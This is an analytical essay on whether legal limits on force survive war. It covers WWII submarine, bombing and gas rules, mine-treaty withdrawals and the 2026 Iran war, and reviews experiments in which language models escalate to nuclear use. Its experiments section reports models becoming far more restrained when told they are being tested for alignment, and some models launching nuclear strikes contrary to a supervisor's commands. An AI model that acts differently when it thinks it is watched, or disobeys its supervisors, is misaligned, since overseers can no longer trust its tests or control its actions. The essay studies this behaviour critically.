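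Russia has reinterpreted a more recent promise, the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in ways that its text does not support. In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, President Putin suggested that a revolution had produced a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

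Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons it could not easily replace in exchange for promises that the Budapest Memorandum provided no means of enforcing. The memorandum required the signatories to consult if questions arose, and to go to the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, but Russia did not attend. Western governments imposed sanctions and eventually sent weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to fight.

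### Submarines, bombing and gas

The Second World War allows a closer comparison because the same governments faced three limits at once. The American political scientist Jeffrey Legro made this comparison in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997).

The rule on submarines was more exact than the rules on bombing and gas. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States had accepted this rule. For bombing there were only draft rules from 1923, which never became a treaty, and promises that several governments made at President Roosevelt's request in September 1939. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas, but neither Japan nor the United States had ratified it. If clear law were enough to make a limit last, the submarine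 rule should have lasted longest.

The limit on submarine attacks against merchant ships began to fail on the day Britain entered the Second World War. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship, and he had acted against orders. Germany denied responsibility, and Britain concluded that an unrestricted submarine campaign had begun. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. Germany replied that such ships were no longer peaceful traders and gradually loosened its rules. By August 1940 its submarines were sinking ships on sight around Britain.

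The limits on bombing broke down in a similar way. Germany had bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and in May 1940 Britain began to attack industrial targets in Germany. In August, German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany began a deliberate bombing campaign against London. Retaliation is supposed to enforce a rule, but in both cases it helped to destroy the rule because each side treated the other's errors as policy.

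The United States dropped the legal limits on submarine warfare in the Pacific without such a spiral. About four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the US Navy's chief of operations sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare. The attack gave American officers an occasion to drop a rule they had discussed dropping months earlier.

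Morrow explains the decision by its one-sided benefits. Japan depended on imports by sea and suffered enormously. The United States also had long supply lines across the Pacific, but Japan never seriously attacked them with its submarines. Nobody punished the Americans later. In written evidence for the Nuremberg trial, Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that the United States had fought this way from the first day. The judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because of Nimitz's evidence.

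In the Second World War, Germany and its main opponents did not use gas against each other in battle, though Germany murdered prisoners with it in its death camps. Each had large stocks and expected the other side to retaliate in kind. Germany had developed nerve gases that its enemies lacked, but German experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

Legro attributes the difference between the three limits to organisational culture, his term for each armed service's beliefs about how to win wars. Germany's submarine officers had prepared to attack trade and pressed for freedom to do so, although they began the war with only 57 boats. The British navy saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet and kept to the rule longer. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on bombing the enemy's homeland. Hardly any army wanted gas, because it drifted with the wind and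 troops who used it had to carry protective equipment and fight in masks.

Legro's theory explains why governments with similar legal duties behaved differently, and why the clearest rule did not last longest. It is less convincing for the United States. American submarine crews had also trained mainly to attack warships, so the theory would suggest restraint, but the order came within hours. The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Military organisations resist losing a weapon they value, and they can quickly come to value one that offers a large enough advantage.

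The ban on gas also survived partly by luck. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Churchill and senior British officers planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England. Britain would have been the first to use gas, in breach of the protocol. Germany never landed, so the ban was not tested when a main power most feared for its survival. Churchill raised the use of gas again in 1944, and his military advisers talked him out of it.

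States broke the ban on gas much more readily when the victim could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. The League of Nations imposed sanctions over the invasion but excluded oil, and it lifted them after Italy had won. Japan used gas widely against China, which had no gas of its own. Both campaigns suggest that fear of retaliation did more than the Protocol to protect British and German soldiers. The Protocol still helped, because it gave both sides a simple rule, no gas at all, that they did not have to negotiate during the war.

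### Leaving before the war comes

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, none of them at war, gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. Lithuania had already given notice that it would leave the convention on cluster munitions, and that withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The governments cited the growing military threat from nearby Russia, which has joined neither treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

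The members that left the mine ban treaty broke no law, because it allows a member to leave with six months' notice. But a member that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the fighting is over, so a government that fears an attack has a reason to leave before a war starts. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave while the fighting continued, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

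The withdrawals can support either side of the argument about law. Five democracies took the treaty seriously enough to leave it openly instead of laying mines in secret, and they gave their neighbours and voters time to object. But they had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed remote, and they left when the mines looked useful. Selection therefore affects who leaves a treaty as well as who joins. The members that remain are those that find it easy to obey, so the treaty's compliance record looks better after the others have gone.

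Finland nevertheless left the treaty with about a million fewer mines, because it had destroyed them while it was a member.

### Whether limits on AI would hold

The ban on gas survived the Second World War partly because a breach would have been obvious, both sides expected to suffer if both used gas, and armies saw little value in it. Gas attacks also could not start quickly, because commanders first had to move stocks forward and protect their own troops, which gave leaders time to think again. Visibility alone was not enough to preserve a limit, since the limits on sinking merchant ships broke down even though breaches were easy to see.

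The table compares these two limits with possible limits on AI. The AI entries are judgments about current technology and doctrine, and no wartime record supports them.

| Limit | Would the enemy see a breach? | Would both sides suffer if both broke it? | How useful does breaking it look? | How quickly could a state break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas (Second World War) | Yes | Yes | Not very | Over days or weeks |
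| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | Yes | Unequally | Very | By one order |
| A person approves any nuclear launch | Probably not | Yes | Not very, if enough missiles would survive an attack | Slowly, if the equipment requires a person |
| A person approves each drone attack | Sometimes | Unequally | Very | By one order, if the software allows it |
| A person approves each cyber counter-attack | Rarely | Yes | Very, if attacks are too fast for people | By one order |
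| Leaders do not rely on AI advice alone | No | Perhaps, through mistaken wars | Very, if leaders trust the system | At once, and perhaps without noticing |

A rule that a person must approve each drone attack looks much more like the submarine rule than the ban on gas. The US Navy began unrestricted submarine warfare in December 1941 with the boats and torpedoes it already had. An army whose drones can already find and attack targets could likewise remove the person from the decision with an order and a change of settings. If Morrow's dates are a guide, it would be more likely to do this in the first days of a war than when it was about to lose.

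Like Italy in its war with Ethiopia, the side with better AI would have little to fear from its enemy, and so the least reason to hold back. Two equally capable armies might both keep people in control, but only if each thought it would be worse off if neither did. The Pentagon's new command for autonomous forces could encourage the opposite belief, if Legro is right that military services come to defend the kind of war they have prepared for.

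Accidents would also be harder to contain. After the *Athenia* sank, Germany and Britain took months to abandon the submarine rule altogether, and better communication might have slowed them further. If a malfunctioning drone attacked a passenger ship, the other side would likewise have to work out whether the attack was an error or a new policy. Its leaders might have only minutes to do so if their own machines could respond by themselves. AI might help in one respect, because a commander can program every machine in a fleet with the same rule but cannot be sure that every soldier will obey it. Morrow's data suggest that rules hold better when individuals have fewer chances to break them.

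Human control of nuclear launch is the limit most likely to hold, at least between countries confident that they could retaliate after any attack. Officers who have spent their careers with two-person rules and physical keys may well resist giving them up, as most armies resisted using gas. But a breach, unlike a gas attack, could go unnoticed.

There is no close historical precedent for limits on software that advises leaders. The limits in these cases all concerned acts that an enemy could feel, such as an invasion, the sinking of a ship or a gas attack. No treaty has tried to restrict what a government may consult before it decides to fight. A leader who came to rely on a system's forecasts could break such a rule without giving an order, while believing that he was keeping it.

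## Experiments with AI models and with people

Earlier wars can't show how leaders behave when software advises them, so researchers simulate crises. In most of these experiments, a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, plays a national leader or a leader's adviser. In a few, the participants are experts, military officers or members of the public. Unlike historians, researchers can change one detail of a crisis, such as a deadline, and run it again.

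Substantial research with AI models began in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of fictional countries and found that all of them tended to escalate. Later experiments use newer models and test more precisely what makes a model attack or hold back.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another or copies of themselves. Each model led one of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more forceful option usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

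In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, in limited strikes on military targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The other side reduced its level of force after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. The rules of the game partly explain this behaviour. They counted lost territory and damaged forces but not dead civilians, so a model was usually penalised for holding back but often not for using nuclear weapons.

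Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when it arrived won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent and won none against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts something like this, because players on a known last turn have no later turns to consider. In one game GPT-5.2 built up a pattern of restraint over 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the last. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. Payne had programmed the game to simulate accidents by replacing some nuclear moves at random with more forceful ones, and one such accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Real leaders seldom know which turn is the last, but one who expects the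 capital to fall within days may reason the same way.

Payne concedes that the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the stories the models were given. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the survival of the state or its government was at stake. Payne told the models in one that success required "decisive nuclear action" and in the other that "all options must be considered", which comes close to recommending the behaviour the experiment then recorded. However, GPT-5.2 also escalated in the other two scenarios, using tactical weapons in a contest over mineral deposits and threatening enemy cities in one over a disputed territory. The approach of certain defeat seems to have been enough to make it escalate, even when the state would have survived.

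None of the seven scenarios mentions international law, and the reasoning that Payne quotes is mostly about credibility, reputation and opportunities that were running out. GPT-5.2 came closest to a legal argument when it described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and wrote that it would avoid population centres. This resembles the rule of distinction, which the model did not name. In another game, Gemini threatened to launch its whole arsenal at the enemy's population centres.

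One scenario also tested how models respond to a warning of attack that may be false, a problem that lawyers debate. The models received high-confidence intelligence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. In one game, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

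### The prospect of defeat

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a simpler experiment to isolate the effect of losing. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a ten-round contest. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent changed only how much of the disputed resource each side held. For five of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs in English in which each launched.

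| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus fits the realist prediction almost perfectly, since it held back until it was about to lose. GPT-5.2 showed no restraint even when it was not losing, and the models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek showed almost none. Claude Haiku fits neither pattern. Touchent deliberately wrote an amoral prompt that said the leadership expected to win and left out civilians, ethics and law. The experiment therefore measures whether a model raises these subjects without being asked.

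Some models' decisions to launch varied with the language. Claude Opus launched in 43 per cent of the losing runs in Japanese, less than half its rate in English. In a further test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the winning scenario in English and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. In the original English runs of the winning scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. Touchent doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

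Talk of survival had much less effect in the largest of these studies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crises, asking them to recommend an action for a real nuclear-armed state. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers then added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Recommendations of nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, but didn't change significantly for the other five. Because the researchers added both statements together, the effect of mentioning survival alone is unknown.

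The results most likely differ because the researchers asked the models to do different things. Payne and Touchent set up contests that a model could win or lose, and winning was easier with nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and declared no winner. A government that told its system to find the quickest way to win would be giving it a task closer to the contests, even if it never mentioned nuclear weapons.

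The recommendations also varied with the country a model advised. The eight models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China referred to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a rare sign that a model's reasoning drew on a declared policy. The models tended not to recommend actual use, but this is only partly restraint in the legal sense, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids threats of force unless the force threatened would be lawful.

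### What moves a model to start a war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) studied the earlier decision, whether to go to war at all, using a conjoint experiment, which varies several facts in every possible combination to separate the average effect of each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the leader of a nuclear-armed power in five invented crises. These resemble the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine, an air campaign to protect civilians, and an attack on a self-governing island seen from both sides. Chupilkin varied seven facts, asked the model for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade), and collected 64,000 answers.

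The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths in the invaded country had the least effect. Chupilkin did not tell the model whether a war would be legal. The factor closest to legality was universal international condemnation, which lowered the score by almost 10 points. Four other models gave the factors broadly similar weights, although their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Oddly, Sonnet became less willing to fight when victory was likely.

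The strength of the legal case also differs between the scenarios, which gives a rough second test. Helping a partner that faces invasion and has asked for help is easier to justify legally than seizing a neighbour's capital to keep it out of a rival alliance. The model scored the first at 43 on average and the second at 33. That gap is less than half the effect of domestic support, and it may have nothing to do with law, since the two scenarios differ in many other ways. The closing question also fits the partner scenario badly, because it asked about invading "Country B", which is the partner.

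In a follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) put a shorter version of the experiment to 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In this version, the stated purpose of the war was to make another government change its policy. No one had attacked the country, and the prompt mentioned no authorisation from the Security Council. Article 2(4) forbids such a war whatever its prospects, so an adviser who treated the law as binding would have answered 0 every time. The average answer was 21, and for 17 of the 20 models the chance of success affected the answer most.

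Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of the prompt. The average fell to 7, and every model became less willing to fight. Civilian deaths were now the largest factor for 12 of the models, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support counted for less than before. The relative weight of civilian deaths hardly changed on average.

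A model that detects it is being tested may show more restraint than it would in a ministry's planning software, which makes test results harder to interpret. The difference could be especially large in a scenario about nuclear war, which a model could easily recognise as artificial.

### Knowing the law and acting on it

Most AI models can correctly answer questions about the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military manuals on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. One question is when an attack expected to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, with 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81 per cent.

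GPT-4o did worse when it had to choose what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model played six countries over 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included negotiation and attacks on airbases, but also attacks on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. All three models attacked civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.5 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.9.

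Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even Llama picked a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time. Three or four deliberate attacks on civilians in one short war would still be serious crimes. Restraint also weakened as the fighting went on. Drinkall estimated the deaths from striking each type of civilian or dual-use target using three historical cases, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that a test of a model's first decision may miss what it recommends a week later.

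Newer models do better in single decisions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 tactical problems built from wars since 1945, many of which raise a legal problem such as human shields or a military post beside a protected building. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the legal tests, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent. When the researchers compressed these small models further, as an army might to fit them into field equipment, compliance fell as low as 7.5 per cent.

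Most violations occurred because a model failed to recognise that a rule applied. Li and colleagues found few signs of models recognising a rule and then choosing to break it, and report fewer violations by models that reasoned step by step before answering. This is encouraging because training can teach a model to look for rules. But all nine models complied slightly more often than they mentioned the relevant rule, so some of their lawful answers may not have come from applying the law. The grading also calls for some caution, because GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded all the answers, including their own, against checklists that military lawyers had written.

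A model's refusal to answer is a poor substitute for legal judgment. The three leading commercial models refused every problem based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any problem drawn from the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was comparable. An officer could infer from these refusals which subjects a company finds sensitive, but could not use them to identify unlawful attacks.

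None of these experiments gave legal instructions to some models and withheld them from others, so they can't show whether such instructions work. Chupilkin's added sentence suggests that even a short instruction could change a model's answers considerably, but other evidence suggests that models may not obey a prohibition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, describes a 2025 experiment in which some of 12 models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. Researchers could test legal instructions directly and cheaply by giving half the models the text of Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter, then checking whether any effect lasted when the state was about to lose.

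### Experts, officers and the public

Models' choices mean little without a comparison with people's, since people also escalate. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much of the general strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling the models to imagine players who were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths hardly changed the results. The discussions the models simulated were also implausibly harmonious, whereas human players argue, and a cautious one may talk the others out of an attack.

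The models in that experiment are now old, and experts have not played most of the later games. Jensen and colleagues have 380,000 answers from models but none from people to compare them with. It is therefore unknown whether experienced officials would have threatened nuclear force less often in the same crises.

In practice, a person would usually receive the model's advice and decide what to do with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A minister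 who has used a chatbot for a few months might well be among those who know a little.

Participants identifying an aircraft could have learned the right answer within seconds, but a leader who asks whether a neighbour will invade may never find out whether the advice was good, especially after acting on it. Erskine and Miller add that models now write so fluently that users may mistake their output for considered, even ethical, judgment. If so, people may defer more readily to a well-written argument for war than to a label on a screen, but the aircraft experiment did not test this.

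Officers may be harder to persuade than the general public. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, ran survey experiments with officers at American war colleges and found that their trust in military AI depended on its technical design, expected effectiveness and oversight. This suggests that soldiers don't simply defer to whatever machine they are given. But the surveys measured how much officers think they would trust a system, and a tired staff with ten minutes to decide may check its output less than they intended to.

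Rivals' beliefs also affect whether a government keeps a person in control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. A frightened government could therefore see an advantage in removing human control and announcing that it has done so.

Voters would probably object to some military uses of AI, but not to most. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They asked about six military uses, three lethal and three non-lethal, ranging from AI that advises people to AI that acts alone. Support fell as the AI became more autonomous, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

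People who thought AI benefited society supported its military use most strongly, followed by those who generally favoured military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them think their country can't do without such a dangerous technology. The same argument is made for an AI arms race, and it means that public fear of AI won't necessarily restrain a government. The six uses differ in how lethal and how automated they are, but not in the level of command that AI advises, so the survey provides little evidence of public support for AI advice on going to war.

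### From the laboratory to the war-room

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers set them up.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation for a real state in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of games |
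| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, then the side with more territory wins | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One last move, with victory certain after a launch | 100% of runs |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. No single row is enough to call GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive. The absolute rates mostly reflect the prompt, but the direction of a change within each experiment does generalize. For example, some models became more violent when they faced a deadline or were losing.

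Some of the samples are also small. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances in Payne's games. If it had a 19 per cent chance of choosing it in each appearance, and the appearances were independent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 14 (0.81 to the power of 14). The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of one in six.

Larger samples reveal a different weakness. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An aide who asks it five times will get at least one such recommendation with a probability of

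1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

An aide who already favours the threat could show the president only that answer, and it would be a genuine output of the system.

Models also have nothing at stake. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model may be able to draw on everything written about nuclear war without having any such fear. Having nothing at stake could also make a model more restrained, since it doesn't panic or worry about losing office. Researchers can't settle this by raising the imaginary stakes in an experiment, because telling a model that millions will die only gives it more text to process. Human volunteers in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war either.

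Results about particular models soon go out of date. Payne published tests of GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and by September Chupilkin was reporting on GPT-5.6. Broad patterns may last longer. For example, the chance of success was one of the two strongest influences on the models Chupilkin tested in 2025, and it was the strongest influence on most of their successors a year later.

The systems that governments use are even harder to judge. Scale AI, an American company, has adapted Meta's Llama model for planning military and intelligence operations, and other contractors combine commercial models with secret data and their own instructions. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the faults of the public versions persist after such changes. But if one sentence can cut a model's tendency to start a war by two thirds, a page of secret instructions could make it far more cautious or aggressive. A defence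 ministry could run all of these tests on its own system, but its rivals would still have to decide whether to believe the results.

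## The 2026 war with Iran as a test

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, for the second time in under a year. Their first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at neighbouring countries that had not joined the attack. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. In early December the war still had no settlement.

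The three governments had very different stakes in the war. Nobody seriously expected the United States to fall. Israel's leaders believed Iran meant to destroy their country once it had the weapons. Iran's government was fighting for its existence from the first day, with its leader dead and President Trump telling Iranians that the country would soon be theirs to take.

### The American case for attacking

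In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D'Alessandra (2026) sorts the reasons American officials gave for the war into protection of Iranian protesters, regime change and self-defence. Only self-defence is a generally accepted ground for using force without the Security Council's approval. Iran's security forces had killed more than 7,000 people since the protests began, and perhaps as many as 30,000, but the killing peaked about a month before the first strikes. D'Alessandra thinks the strikes came too late for a rescue and look more like punishment, which would also be unlawful.

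On 10 March Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent the Security Council the letter that Article 51 requires. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes its main claims. Waltz called the attacks necessary and proportionate self-defence and said the United States was also acting "in the collective self-defense of" Israel. He described an international armed conflict in which Iran was waging a war of annihilation against Israel, partly through groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

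Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave a fuller argument on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), reposted by the Jewish Virtual Library. He argued that the war was already under way before 28 February. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and Iran and militias it supports had attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria well over 100 times between 2021 and 2024. In his view, these attacks belonged to armed conflicts that were still going on. He considered the ceasefire of June 2025, which stopped the twelve-day war, only a pause, because no party had declared the conflict over and all of them were planning for more fighting.

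Rubinstein's argument depends mostly on how he then extended a 2016 statement by Brian Egan, who held his post under President Obama. Egan had said that a state lawfully defending itself against an armed group need not show before every new strike that the group is about to attack. Rubinstein applied this to a war between states, and added that a government in an ongoing conflict also need not reassess whether force is necessary and proportionate. On this theory the United States did not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent, and he expressly declined to rely on imminence. He still argued that a state can't be expected to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch.

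### What the critics and defenders dispute

Most international lawyers who wrote about the war rejected the American case. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) makes the central objection, that Rubinstein mixed up two bodies of law. The existence of an armed conflict determines whether the Geneva Conventions apply, not who is entitled to use force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone thinks this excused Russia from justifying its full-scale invasion in 2022. The threshold for an armed conflict is also so low that capturing a single soldier can be enough to meet it.

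Rubinstein's theory could also help Iran. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If that conflict never ended, Iran could say that its own right of self-defence never ended either, and that it could lawfully have struck an American base in December 2025 without waiting for another attack. Rubinstein would presumably answer that Iran had started the fighting. His argument would then depend on who attacked first and when, and Just Security points out that he gave no precise date for the start of either conflict.

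The administration's own statements also conflicted with the claim that the conflict had continued since June 2025. That month Trump announced an "Official END" to the war, and in October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. American law also requires a president to stop hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. If the conflict had continued since June 2025, the 60 days ran out long before the new attack.

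Other objections concern the facts. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel between the end of the 2025 war and 28 February. Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials in Damascus. As for the militias, the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that arming a group does not by itself make the supplier responsible for an armed attack.

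There was also little sign that diplomatic options had been exhausted. Shortly before the attack, Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). On 17 March the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) finds the 2026 attack harder to justify than Israel's June 2025 attack, which the lawyers who wrote it had accepted as part of a continuing defence against Iran and its allies. Its reasons are that ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

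Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defends the attack in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He agrees with Rubinstein that the conflict was already under way. He cites the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that Iran's attacks triggered a right of self-defence that lasted until Iran lost the will or the ability to continue them. He also draws on the "accumulation of events" doctrine, under which a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack. Several states, including Iran, have relied on this doctrine.

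The United States has also long held that any illegal use of force, however minor, can trigger the right of self-defence. Harold Koh defended this position in 2012 as the State Department's legal adviser. Together these points give the United States a respectable case for having responded to the militia attacks when they happened. They do much less to justify killing Iran's leader more than a year after the attacks that Rubinstein lists.

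Dunlap's second justification is that Iran did pose an imminent threat, if imminence means the last good opportunity to act. Iran's air defences were weak after the 2025 war, and it was trying to buy replacements. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or a year and a half Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it from building a bomb. But a year is a long time for diplomacy, which is Roscini's answer to early forecasts of attack. Treating weak air defences as part of the legal case is also a problem, because it would make an attack easier to justify as the enemy became weaker.

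The third justification is humanitarian. Dunlap compares the massacre of protesters with the killings that led NATO to intervene in Kosovo in 1999, but acknowledges that most commentators think that intervention was unlawful. Rubinstein did not adopt this argument.

Governments were less critical of the attack than the lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies, and Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation broke the rules but called it justified. Spain and later Italy said the attack was illegal, and China and Russia condemned it.

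Just Security suggests two ideas that might explain the mild reactions. One is that an illegal war can be legitimate if the target is bad enough. The other is a right of self-preservation, under which the law can't make a state wait for a fatal attack when the Security Council won't protect it. This second idea is close to Dean Acheson's view that a state's survival lies outside the law. Israel has the better claim to such a right, because Iran's leaders have long called for its destruction. But when Israel invoked that danger in 2026, its own attacks had just reduced it.

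### AI and the decision to attack

The main press accounts of AI in this war are about targeting. Lyngaas's CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes software that searched data and offered commanders possible targets. Accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike cover the same kind of use. None of these accounts describes a system that advised Trump on whether to go to war, but governments seldom disclose how such advice reaches a leader.

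The reported reasons for the timing of Trump's attack would have made sense decades ago. Just Security reports that a chance to kill Khamenei set the date, and argues that Trump had grown bolder after American forces seized Venezuela's president in January. AI may have helped analysts find Khamenei, which would fit the indirect influence that Erskine and Miller described in 2024, but this is only a guess.

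More accurate forecasting software might not have changed the decision. *Ceasefire Without End* (Stuster, 2026) reports that American intelligence suggested Iran's regime was unlikely to collapse and that instability would strengthen its Revolutionary Guards, while American and Israeli officials still hoped to install someone new. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a European official who told Reuters in November that the war had rallied power around Iran's hardliners and made the nuclear problem worse. If both accounts are right, the analysts' warning was sound and their leaders did not act on it.

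### A thousand targets a day

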